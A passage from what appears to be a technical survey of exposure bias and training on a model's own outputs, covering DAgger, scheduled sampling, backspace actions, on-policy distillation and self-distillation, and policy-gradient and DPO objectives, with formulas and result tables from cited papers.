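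$$u = \max_{s,a,t}\,\big[\,Q^*_t(s,a) - Q^*_t(s,\pi^*(s))\,\big].$$

A small $u$ means that the expert can repair any mistake cheaply. Write $e_\pi$ for how often the policy disagrees with the expert in the states the policy itself reaches. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,e_\pi.$$

The proof considers runs in which the policy controls the first $t$ steps and the expert controls the rest. As $t$ goes from $0$ to $T$, each increase by one hands a single step from the expert to the policy, in a state the policy has reached by itself. The handover changes nothing unless the two disagree in that state, and a disagreement adds at most $u$ to the total loss. Adding up the $T$ handovers gives the bound, which has $u$ in place of one of the two factors of $T$ in the quadratic bound.

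Two text tasks show how much this can matter. Suppose a model has 1,000 tokens to solve a problem, and each token that is wrong or used to repair an error incurs a penalty of one unit. If the model writes a wrong intermediate figure, an expert who takes over can point out the mistake and redo the calculation in 20 tokens. Then $u = 20$, and with $e_\pi = 0.001$ the bound is 20 units. Now suppose the model has to write out a 1,000-digit product with no room for working, and one wrong digit makes the whole number worthless. An expert who takes over after a wrong first digit cannot correct it, so $u = 1{,}000$ and the bound is 1,000 units, the same as $eT^2$ with that error rate.

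Recoverability depends on the task and the expert, so it differs from the recovery rate $r$ of the two-state model, which measures how quickly a model recovers without help. An expert may easily repair a mistake that the model never recovers from on its own.

He, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *PivotOPD*, found this pattern in ALFWorld, the simulated household, where a program that sees the full environment can compute the shortest way to finish from any state. They looked for actions that lengthened this route or made the task unsolvable, and found at least one in 59% of the failed runs of three Qwen3 models. The first one typically came around turn 8 to 12 of 30, and the models wasted the remaining turns without recovering. The researchers then replayed 72 failed runs of the smallest model with different interventions:

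| Intervention | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Replace the first such mistake with the best action | 59% |
| Keep the mistake, but force the best action at the next two turns | 58% |

Most of these mistakes therefore did little lasting damage, although the model had not recovered from them on its own. The comparison slightly favors late repair because it gets two expert actions instead of one.

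The bound is useful only if $e_\pi$ is small. Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, DAgger has produced at least one policy whose error on the states it reaches itself is close to the error of the best single policy on all the states collected. Their proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which is generally not true for neural networks.

Even the best single policy may be poor. In Kääriäinen's labeling task, an expert who knows the true label loses only one item to a slip, so $u = 1$. But the program sees only its own last label, which looks the same whether it is right or wrong, so no number of expert corrections can teach it to notice a slip. Over 100 items, the program disagrees with the expert 4.7% of the time, and the bound gives $1 \times 100 \times 0.047 = 4.7$ wrong labels, which is exactly the number it makes. Even when the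 learner can use the expert's answers, the lower bound of Foster and colleagues shows that those answers are not guaranteed to beat cloning with log loss.

### Why a document cannot label a new prefix

DAgger needs an expert who can continue any prefix the model writes, but a document records only one author's choices. If the author wrote "I live in New York" and the model writes "I live in Los", the document doesn't show which word should come next. The author would presumably write "Angeles", but can't be consulted.

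Some tasks avoid the problem because the input fixes the right answer whatever the learner has written so far. Ross and colleagues tested one in which a program reads a handwritten word letter by letter, using its previous guess as a clue. If it misreads the first letter, the right answer for the second is still the letter in the image. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. By 2015, researchers had built a "dynamic oracle" for grammatical parsing, which adjusts the target to the parser's own earlier decisions, but nobody had an equivalent for open-ended text.

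*Scheduled sampling* follows DAgger in training the learner on states it reaches itself, as far as a fixed document allows. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) gave the model the true previous token with probability $\lambda$ at each position in training, and otherwise a token it had just sampled. They started $\lambda$ close to 1 and lowered it gradually, so that the model was trained on more of its own text as it improved. The target was always the next token of the original document.

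They tested this on image captions, with a score called BLEU-4 that measures overlap with human captions in sequences of up to four words:

| Previous words shown in training | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| Always the true ones | 28.8 |
| Increasingly the model's own | 30.6 |
| Increasingly random ones | 29.2 |
| Always the model's own | 11.2 |

The method helped its developers win a captioning competition that year. Using random words in place of the model's own predictions during training gave about a fifth of the gain, so part of the benefit may have come from making training noisier rather than from showing the model its own mistakes.

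### Huszár's objection

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that scheduled sampling rewards a model for learning the wrong distribution. Suppose half the training sentences are "I live in New York" and the other half are "I live in Los Angeles". In one of the New York sentences, scheduled sampling randomly replaces "New" with the model's own sample, "Los". The target is still "York", so the model learns to write "I live in Los York".

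This is more than an occasional bad example. When the model samples the first word of the name, its choice has no connection with the author's, so the second word in the document has no connection with what the model sees. Let $z$ be the first word and $q_2$ the overall frequency of each second word. If the model already gets the first word's frequencies right, the second-word prediction with the lowest loss is

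$$\pi(\cdot \mid z) = \lambda\, q(\cdot \mid z) + (1-\lambda)\, q_2(\cdot).$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, this model writes "York" after "Los" a quarter of the time. A model that had learned both names perfectly would have an infinite loss, because it gives "Los York" zero probability. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the best prediction no longer depends on the first word. In a longer text, the model would learn which words are common at each position and ignore the entire prefix, so its earlier mistakes would not affect its later predictions.

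The captioning model trained only on its own words scored poorly, which fits this analysis, though Bengio and colleagues thought the task was too hard to learn that way. Huszár speculated that the intermediate schedule worked because training stopped before the model reached the objective's true optimum.

Huszár traced the original problem to the direction of the KL divergence. Forward KL heavily penalizes a model for giving low probability to text the author would write, so a model with limited capacity spreads its probability widely and also produces text the author never would. Reverse KL penalizes the model for producing such text instead. But computing it requires the author's probability for text the model wrote, and a collection of documents doesn't supply that either.

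### A backspace action

If a model can delete its last token, a document can provide the correct action for some bad prefixes. When the model adds any wrong token to the author's text, the correct action is to delete it, which restores a prefix with a known continuation. Deletion also changes the decision process, because the state can now shrink as well as grow. A wrong token that could not otherwise be repaired now uses up about two actions, the token itself and its deletion.

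In *SequenceMatch*, Cundy and Ermon (2023) trained a language model with a backspace action. They occasionally inserted a random token into a training document, followed by a backspace and the original continuation. The training label for the position before the random token was still the correct token, so the model learned to delete the error without learning to make it.

They also replaced log loss with an objective that counts text the model has sampled. Let $d_q$ and $d_\pi$ be how often each pair of prefix and next action occurs in the documents and in the model's own text, with later steps weighted less, and let $m$ be the average of the two. The objective is a version of the $\chi^2$ divergence:

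$$\sum m\left(\frac{d_q}{m} - 1\right)^2.$$

A pair that only the model produces has $d_q = 0$ and adds $m$, which is half its frequency in the model's text, to the total. The same pair adds nothing to the sum that defines forward KL. The objective therefore penalizes a model for the time it spends in prefixes the documents lack, and the backspace lets the model leave those prefixes by deleting tokens. One can estimate the divergence from samples of the documents and the model's text, without knowing the author's probabilities.

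Cundy and Ermon fine-tuned the open model Llama-2-7B on web pages and had it continue passages of 256 tokens. They scored the continuations with MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human ones and has a maximum of 1.

| Training | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.85 | 6.99 |
| Log loss, with backspace examples | 0.84 | 7.02 |
| Log loss, with a penalty for repetition | 0.89 | 7.10 |
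| SequenceMatch | 0.91 | 7.13 |

Backspace examples without the new objective did not help, so the gain depended on the objective. The margin over the repetition penalty is within the error bars, which are about 0.02. Perplexity got slightly worse even though the generated text got better.

Accuracy on multiplication also rose, from 49% to between 53% and 56%, depending on how many errors the researchers had inserted in training. In an addition and subtraction task, the model learned more from plausible wrong digits than from random tokens. When Cundy and Ermon planted wrong digits in four solutions, the model deleted them every time, though only two of the four final answers in their table are correct (three, according to the caption). Sampling and the more complex loss made each training step on long text take about five times as long.

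### What current training kept

Two ideas from these older experiments with recurrent networks and Llama 2 are still in use. One is backtracking. In *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025), the model still learned to write a special token to backtrack after a wrong step in a partial solution. Current reasoning models usually backtrack in ordinary words. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) detects this by searching for terms such as "wait", "mistake" and "recalculate", and a manual check found that 94% of the matches were actual corrections or recalculations. Unlike a backspace, a written correction leaves the error in the prefix, but it also suits agents whose actions have already changed something outside the text.

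The other is DAgger's division of labor, in which the learner produces the states and an expert labels them. It became practical for text once a stronger model could act as the expert, since a model can continue any prefix. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained small agents to fix bugs in real software. At each turn, either the student or the teacher acted, with the teacher acting less often over time, and the teacher labeled every state. A student with four billion parameters trained this way solved 27.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of bug fixing, compared with 22.9% after fine-tuning on the teacher's successful runs.

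Li and colleagues also measured the student's reverse KL divergence from the teacher on prefixes the student had generated. With ordinary fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 nats per token, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With the DAgger-style method, it stayed near 0.10.

A variant lets the student begin a session and the expert finish it. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) switched models at a random turn and kept only sessions whose final code passed its tests. This loses DAgger's guarantee, because the expert doesn't label the states before the switch, but it gives each session an outcome that can be checked.

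Training only on the expert's turns, with the student's turns used purely as context, raised a 32-billion-parameter student from 31.2% to 40.0% on SWE-bench Verified. The training mix also included complete expert sessions. When the student's turns were trained on as well, the score was only 31.8%, even though every session had ended in success. In a smaller model, training on the student's turns made no difference.

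An expert's label for each step can also be wrong or premature. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) objects that DAgger relies entirely on the teacher, even though teachers make mistakes and many actions prove right or wrong only several steps later. Filtering sessions by their final result, as Lauffer and colleagues did, removes some bad labels but not all. Some successful sessions contained long loops of repeated actions, and without a separate filter for these, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 36.4% instead of 40.0%.

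## Distilling a teacher model on the student's own outputs

*On-policy distillation* trains a student model on its own responses, using the probability a teacher model assigns to each token, including the mistakes. As in DAgger, the student produces the sequences and the teacher provides the training signal, but here the teacher only has to score the student's tokens, not write better ones.

In ordinary distillation, the teacher writes the responses and the student learns to predict them token by token. If the developers also have the teacher's probabilities, the student can match those too, and so learn about tokens the teacher might have written but didn't. Either way, every prefix in training comes from the teacher.

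### How the training works

Thinking Machines describes a loop of five steps:

1. The student writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and the system stores the probability it gave each token.
2. The teacher processes each finished response and computes its own probability for the same tokens. Because the text already exists, this takes a single pass, which is much cheaper than writing.
3. The system gives each token a score, the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
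4. An update makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable.
5. The updated student writes new responses, and the loop repeats.

With $\pi$ for the student and $q$ for the teacher, the score, or *advantage*, of token $y_t$ at prefix $s_t$ is

$$A_t = \log q(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t).$$

The loss behind it is a reverse KL divergence, averaged over the student's own prefixes:

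$$L_{\text{OPD}}(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi^t}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

This differs from the deployment loss $L_{\text{deploy}}$ only in the direction of the KL.

Suppose the student has written "12 × 15 =" and three tokens could come next:

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score if the student writes it |
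|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 0.6 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| 180 | 0.3 | 0.9 | +1.10 |
| 190 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.69 |

The scores average −1.23 when weighted by the student's probabilities, so the reverse KL at this prefix is 1.23 nats. A KL divergence is never negative, so the average score is never positive, however good the student is.

If the student writes "170", the update makes that answer less probable, but the score doesn't indicate which token should replace it. Song and Zheng explain that a negative score raises the logit (the network's output before the softmax) of every token the student didn't write, in proportion to the student's current probability for it. Here "180" gains three times as much as "190" because the student already gave it three times the probability. The high probability the teacher gives "180" affects the update only when the student writes "180". If the student gave the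 right answer a probability of one in a million, it would almost never learn it this way. Thinking Machines therefore fine-tunes the student on teacher-written text first, so that the student is likely enough to write the tokens it needs.

The score also leaves out everything that comes later. A token determines which prefixes the student reaches next, so the exact gradient of $L_{\text{OPD}}$ would credit each token with the scores of all the tokens after it. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows why most systems omit these later scores. Its worst-case bound on the variance of the update grows with the length $T$ as $T^4$ when they are included and as $T^2$ when they are not. Thinking Machines tried including them and found no improvement. Without them, however, the student learns how to continue from each prefix it reaches, but not to avoid prefixes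 from which it will later do badly.

### From GKD and MiniLLM to released models

Two methods from 2023, GKD and MiniLLM, brought student-written text into language model distillation. As Song and Zheng describe them, GKD lets developers choose what share of the training responses the student writes and which divergence to minimize, while MiniLLM minimizes the reverse KL between whole responses and so takes later prefixes into account. Reverse KL penalizes a student for writing things the teacher wouldn't, which suits a student too small to copy everything the teacher does.

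The 2025 post by Thinking Machines builds on both methods and on results from the Qwen3 models, which it reproduces from their technical report. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems:

| Training of the Qwen3 student | AIME 2024 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on teacher text | 55.0% | Not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

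Thinking Machines fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on teacher-written answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 updates. An extrapolation from smaller runs suggests that reaching 70% with more teacher-written text would have taken about two million prompts. That would require 9 times as much compute as on-policy distillation if the text already existed, and about 30 times as much if it had to be generated.

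Distillation takes less training than reinforcement learning partly because it scores every token instead of giving one score for the whole response. When Thinking Machines trained a model with reinforcement learning and then distilled the result back into the original model, the student caught up with the teacher in fewer than 10 updates, compared with 70 for the reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning still had to come first, because it produced the teacher.

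*Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the released models that use on-policy distillation. A common use is to merge specialists. Developers train several copies of one model with reinforcement learning, each in a different field such as mathematics or coding. The copies then all teach one student, each in its own field. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash instead merged their specialists by fine-tuning on text the specialists had written.

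### When the student's text misleads the teacher

In an example from Thinking Machines, a student model has to say how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan. The answer is zero because they melt, but the student treats the question as arithmetic. The teacher, which solves the problem on its own, gives low scores to the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning. It doesn't penalize the wrong final answer, because it is entirely predictable from the text before it.

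The scores were useful in this case because they marked where the mistake began. After that point, they measured only how well each token continued a mistaken argument. Thinking Machines calls the reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means behavior that the teacher makes probable, but the teacher's probabilities depend on the prefix, which the student writes. The teacher is also a language model, and it continues patterns for the same reasons the student does. Fu and colleagues show a student stuck in a repetition loop to whose repeated tokens the teacher also assigned high probability, so the scores did little to discourage the loop.

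*Backtracking When It Strays* uses the term *reversed exposure bias* for the problem that the teacher has to predict tokens after prefixes unlike those it would write itself. Some of the paper's evidence for this problem is weak. For instance, it finds that the student gives its own tokens a higher probability than the teacher does, but any model that differs from the student would give those tokens a lower log-probability on average.

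A better test is to let the teacher finish the student's text and check the answer. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the teacher's success rate from a given prefix to measure how much to trust its scores there. If the teacher succeeds from a prefix only 10% of the time, a student that copied it perfectly from that point on would also succeed only 10% of the time.

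Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on long solutions in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. When the teacher and student each continued from the first 1,000 tokens of a student's response, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher. After 16,000 tokens, the difference was 2 points. They used only responses longer than 16,000 tokens, many of which had probably gone wrong, so the decline may be milder in ordinary text. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) examined right and wrong responses separately and found a marked decline along the wrong ones, so its method trains on all of a correct response but only the beginning of an incorrect one.

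If the scores are least reliable after mistakes, on-policy distillation should do worst on problems the student can't solve. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 904 problems it had solved at most three-quarters of the time. Accuracy fell in all eight setups they counted, even though the student's KL divergence from the teacher kept falling. With a smaller student and easier problems, the same training code raised accuracy from 43.6% to 48.2%.

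The direction of this result fits the explanation, but the measurements are noisy. Three repeats of one setup changed the score on AIME 2024 by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points, and the untrained student's score ranged from 40.0% to 46.7%. A baseline that scored high by chance can also make every setup compared with it look bad. The successful run had a different student, teacher and set of problems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training on failures.

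Several methods try to keep the teacher working with familiar kinds of text. *Backtracking When It Strays* monitors the student's reasoning and, when the teacher assigns a step too low a probability, returns to an earlier step and has the teacher continue from there. In the training text, the correction follows the student's mistake, so the student also trains on an example of recovery. This raised reasoning scores by about 3% on average. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) instead adapts the teacher to student-written prefixes before distillation.

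### Rollouts from the initial student

In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a simpler remedy, which they call *semi-on-policy distillation*. The student wrote one response to each prompt before training, and they reused those responses throughout. The prefixes and the teacher's probabilities stay fixed, but the system recomputes the student's probabilities at every update, so the scores still change as the student learns.

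They compared this with fully on-policy distillation for 17 pairs of teacher and student, with models of 1.5 billion to 235 billion parameters. Within each pair, both methods used the same mathematics prompts in the same order, the same objective and the same limit on response length. They measured average accuracy on four recent competition sets over the course of training. The fixed rollouts did better in 14 of the 17 pairs, by up to 7.6 points on average over training and up to 13.1 points at the end. In the other three, they did worse by 0.3 to 1.4 points. Four of the 14 wins were by less than a point, so the count overstates how one-sided the results are, but the large differences all favor the fixed rollouts.

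One pair, a student with 4 billion parameters and a teacher with 30 billion, also shows how much the length limit matters:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 18.3 |
| On-policy, responses of up to 16,000 tokens | 44.9 |
| On-policy, responses of up to 4,000 tokens | 52.5 |
| Fixed rollouts of up to 4,000 tokens | 57.4 |
| Teacher | 62.1 |

Fixing the rollouts accounts for 4.9 points of the 12.5-point difference between the second and fourth rows, and the shorter limit accounts for the rest. Training on fixed rollouts took 31 GPU-hours, compared with 77 for on-policy training with the same limit and 199 with the longer one.

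The advantage was largest where teacher and student disagreed most at the start. To measure agreement, Zhao and colleagues took each model's 64 most probable tokens at every position of the initial student's responses and computed the share that appeared in both lists. Across the 17 pairs, this overlap correlated at −0.73 with the gain from fixing the rollouts. They recommend measuring overlap before choosing a method.

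Overlap is only a rough guide, however. Among the nine pairs with overlaps between 57% and 64%, gains ranged from 1.5 to 7.6 points and were almost unrelated to overlap. The correlation comes mainly from the difference between these pairs and those with overlaps around 70% or higher. The pairs above 70% also come from other model families, so something else about those families could explain part of the correlation.

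Zhao and colleagues also replaced the student's fixed responses with the teacher's and left everything else the same. The student's responses worked better in both pairs they tested, so the benefit depends on the student having written the text, not just on the dataset being fixed. The initial student has to be competent, though. When it was a base model with no instruction tuning, its responses were too weak and fully on-policy training did better.

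### Growing responses and self-correction loops

Fresh rollouts may do worse because they often deteriorate during training. In 15 of the 16 pairs that Zhao and colleagues tracked, on-policy responses toward the end of training were between 7% and 113% longer than the initial student's. One problem was to find the hundreds digit of a sum. The initial student answered correctly in 5,688 tokens. After 201 on-policy updates, the student found the right digit less than halfway through its response, but kept reasoning about it until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens without giving an answer.

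Longer responses take the student further from text the teacher would write, which makes the teacher's scores less reliable. Training on those scores can then make the student's next responses worse. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this explanation. In student-teacher pairs with low overlap, switching students from fixed rollouts to fresh ones lowered their accuracy to about the level of students trained fully on-policy from the start. In a pair with high overlap, the same switch improved accuracy.

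The change can also be sudden. *Demystifying OPD* (2026) describes runs that were stable until the share of responses that repeated themselves or hit the length limit jumped and stayed high. Combining a penalty for moving too far from a reference model with some training on fixed responses prevented most of this.

*When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) traces some of the growth in response length to models that use different tokens to mark the end of a response. If the teacher rarely uses the student's end marker, it gives that token a low probability, and the student learns not to stop. A similar problem occurs when the two models split the same text into tokens differently. A student that averaged 28.2 on five mathematics tests before distillation reached 36.4 after it, and 40.7 when Fu and colleagues excluded the problematic special tokens from training. Even without the exclusion, the student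 reached 41.7 when they compared the two models on a set of tokens to which the teacher gave high probability, instead of only on the token the student wrote.

Li and colleagues found that using one sampled token worked about as well as a comparison over as many as 64 tokens. Their teacher was a further-trained copy of the student, so the two presumably split text into tokens the same way, which may be why the simpler score was enough.

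### Which teachers help

Li and colleagues propose that on-policy distillation succeeds only if the teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher has learned something the student hasn't. A teacher can score higher than the student on tests without meeting either condition.

Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, using two teachers that were about equally good at mathematics. The first teacher was a copy of the student that had gone through reinforcement learning. With this teacher, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. The second was a seven-billion-parameter model from the same family as the student, trained in the same way but without reinforcement learning. The student learned nothing from the second teacher, even though it scored slightly higher than the first.

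They then reversed the roles and used the earlier version to teach its successor, which lost almost exactly what reinforcement learning had added. The seven-billion-parameter teacher scored slightly higher than the successor, yet training on it pulled the successor down to the same level. So on-policy distillation moves the student toward the teacher's habits, whether or not they are better than its own.

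In successful runs, the overlap between the student's and teacher's most probable tokens rose from about 72% to 91%, while in failed runs it barely changed. Distillation from the larger teacher failed even though its scores were informative overall. Averaged over each response, they separated correct from incorrect responses slightly better than the successful teacher's did. Li and colleagues suspect that the larger teacher's scores at different tokens pulled the student's weights in conflicting directions, so their effects mostly canceled out, but they haven't tested this.

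Li and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the student on the teacher's text before on-policy distillation if the two models reason too differently at first. Zhao and colleagues found that this step lowered final accuracy when they followed it with fixed rollouts. Their different starting models may explain the conflict. Li and colleagues began with a base model that had never learned to answer in the teacher's style, while Zhao and colleagues began with models that already followed instructions well.

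### Tuned distillation on teacher text

Xie and colleagues asked whether developers need student-written text at all when every teacher is a specialist trained from the student's own starting checkpoint. They compared on-policy distillation with three methods that take less compute. Two trained only on the teachers' text, while the third kept the teachers' earlier turns in multi-turn tasks but let the student write the current response. They chose a learning rate separately for each method and used only prompts that a specialist had handled successfully.

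Across four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, all four methods recovered between 93% and 99% of the specialists' gains, and none was consistently best. For the largest model, on-policy training took 15 to 23 times as many GPU-hours as plain fine-tuning, not counting the one-time generation of the teachers' text.

They also repeated four published comparisons in which on-policy distillation had beaten fine-tuning by 5.5, 6.6, 34.3 and 6.0 points. When they tuned the learning rates for both methods and fine-tuned only on successful teacher responses, the differences fell to 0.5, 2.8, 2.8 and 0.1 points. In the second comparison, filtering the responses slightly hurt fine-tuning, and without it the difference was 2.0 points. Much of the published advantage therefore came from weak baselines.

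In one experiment that used teachers with eight billion parameters to train a student with 1.7 billion on agent tasks, on-policy distillation was worse than fine-tuning at teaching the new skill but better at preserving old ones. Fine-tuning recovered 99% of the gains, compared with 73% for on-policy distillation. But fine-tuning also lowered the student's scores on unrelated tasks by 14.8 points, while on-policy distillation lowered them by 3.3.

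### Teaching a model with a better-informed copy of itself

A teacher doesn't have to be a larger or more specialized model. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the teacher is the same model as the student, but its prompt contains extra material, such as a worked solution. This material is called *privileged information* because the model won't have it in use. If $c$ is the extra material, the score is

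$$A_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The student writes its response from the ordinary prompt $x$. The model then recomputes each token's probability with the solution in its context. If the solution raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the token's score is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$.

The information given to the teacher can greatly affect how well the student learns. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), a model learned new facts from articles. It answered 89% of questions correctly when its teacher was given both the article and a worked answer, and 75% when the teacher was given only the article.

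For mathematics, it is less clear that the gains come from the solution. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, ran the same training with and without a reference solution. Their teacher copy had its thinking mode switched on, while the student answered directly. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters achieved much of its gain without any solution, and adding the solution brought a modest further improvement. In SmolLM3-3B, full reasoning traces added two percentage points. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* found that a solution to a different problem could work better than the correct one on several benchmarks. In these cases, the training seems mostly to have strengthened reasoning that the model could already do.

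Self-distillation closely resembles the remedy for self-delusion, in which an expert who knows a hidden fact responds to choices the model made without that fact. But the student can learn only behavior that is possible without the teacher's extra material. Suppose the teacher copy is given the answer to a problem, 7. It may make "7" very probable as the first token, before any working. On the next problem, it may do the same for "12". The student doesn't have the answers, so it learns a blend of the two predictions and ends up guessing early. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites a finding of this kind, along with evidence that self-distillation is better at shortening correct responses than at fixing incorrect ones.

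Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient*, point out that a teacher given the solution can still reward tokens that look reasonable in a response with a wrong answer. They therefore combine the token scores with a check of the final answer and apply the scores only to responses that did better than average for their prompt.

### What is left of the exposure-bias explanation

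Exposure bias doesn't seem to be the main obstacle in distillation. If it were, students trained only on their teachers' histories should do much worse than students trained on their own, especially in long tasks, where a mistake has plenty of time to spread. Xie and colleagues tested agent tasks with many turns, and students trained only on the teachers' histories still recovered at least 93% of the gains. The theory of Foster and colleagues suggests a partial explanation, which is that a student that starts from the same checkpoint as its teacher can probably represent the teacher's policy closely. Cloning with log loss then needn't accumulate errors. There must be other reasons too, because fine-tuning also recovered nearly all the gains on agent tasks when the teacher was almost five times the student's size.

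There is some evidence that student-written prefixes help, including the two pairs that Zhao and colleagues tested with teacher-written responses. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) also reports a score of 59.5 on finance questions after training on the student's own prefixes, compared with 57.6 for the teacher's prefixes and 58.7 for the teacher's complete responses. The benefit may depend on the objective. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) independently varied who wrote the text and the direction of the KL divergence. With forward KL, students did well whoever had written the text, while with reverse KL they did better on text they had written themselves. Zhao and colleagues used the reverse-KL score in both arms of their comparison, which may have put the teacher-written text at a disadvantage. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* also found that student-written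 text helped students generalize to harder arithmetic puzzles with either KL direction, but later reinforcement learning didn't reliably preserve that advantage.

The strictest form of the explanation, that the prefixes should always come from the current student, doesn't hold for pairs with low overlap, where the initial student's text worked better. This result is still consistent with a weaker claim, that a student can benefit from practice on text like its own if the teacher's scores on that text are reliable. Accuracy alone can't show how much of a gain comes from reducing exposure bias, because the same changes also affect response length, the quality of the scores and how much the student forgets. A more direct test would measure excess accumulated error alongside accuracy, as Chen and colleagues did for models that answer questions about images.

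## Reinforcement learning and preference training on the model's own samples

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own responses, but it replaces the teacher with a grader, which can be much simpler. A program that runs a test suite can check whether code works without being able to write any.

### The policy gradient

Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and $r(x, y)$ the grader's reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The aim of training is to raise the average reward,

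$$J(\theta) = \sum_x \rho(x) \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y).$$

Its gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest. Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the weights, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Therefore

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

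This is the *policy gradient*. The sum over all possible responses is too large to compute, but we can estimate it by averaging over responses sampled from the model. The simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, samples some responses and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. The formula assumes that the samples come from the exact model being updated, which is only approximately true in large training systems.

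The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the same gradient can be arranged by prefix. Let $Q_\pi(s, a)$ be the average final reward when the model writes token $a$ at prefix $s$ and then continues by itself. Then

$$\nabla J = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi^t}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)} \big[\, Q_\pi(s, a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \,\big].$$

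The prefixes come from $d_\pi^t$, the model's own state distribution, as in the deployment loss. $Q_\pi$ also accounts for everything that follows a token, which the usual scores in on-policy distillation leave out. Suppose the grader in the toy language gives zero to every text that begins BB. The model then learns not to write the second B, but it learns nothing about how to continue after BB, because every continuation earns the same reward. An expert labeling that prefix, as in DAgger, would teach the model how to continue.

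If all responses earned the same reward, the average gradient would be zero, since the probabilities must add up to one. Subtracting a constant from every reward therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged, and a good choice of constant makes the estimate less noisy. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt, compares each reward with the average for that prompt, and makes responses with below-average rewards less probable.

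The earlier example of "12 × 15 =" shows how this differs from supervised fine-tuning. Suppose the grader gives 1 for "180" and 0 for anything else. The last two columns show how strongly each method pushes each logit, on average:

| Next token | Model's probability | Policy gradient | Fine-tuning on "180" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 0.6 | −0.18 | −0.6 |
| 180 | 0.3 | +0.21 | +0.7 |
| 190 | 0.1 | −0.03 | −0.1 |

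Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning push the model in the same direction, but the policy gradient is 0.3 times as strong as the fine-tuning gradient because the model writes "180" only 30% of the time. When there is one right answer, this factor always equals the model's current probability of giving it. If that probability were one in a million, fine-tuning would push at nearly full strength, and reinforcement learning would push a millionth as hard.

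### Training on a fixed set of answer pairs

Many qualities of an answer have no program that can check them, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict these choices and then grades new responses from the model in training. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the recorded pairs. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, its loss is

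$$-\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. No other answer appears in it.

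That allows the following outcome, here with $\beta = 1$:

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer in the data | 1% | 0.5% |
| Rejected answer in the data | 1% | 0.005% |
| All other answers | 98% | 99.495% |

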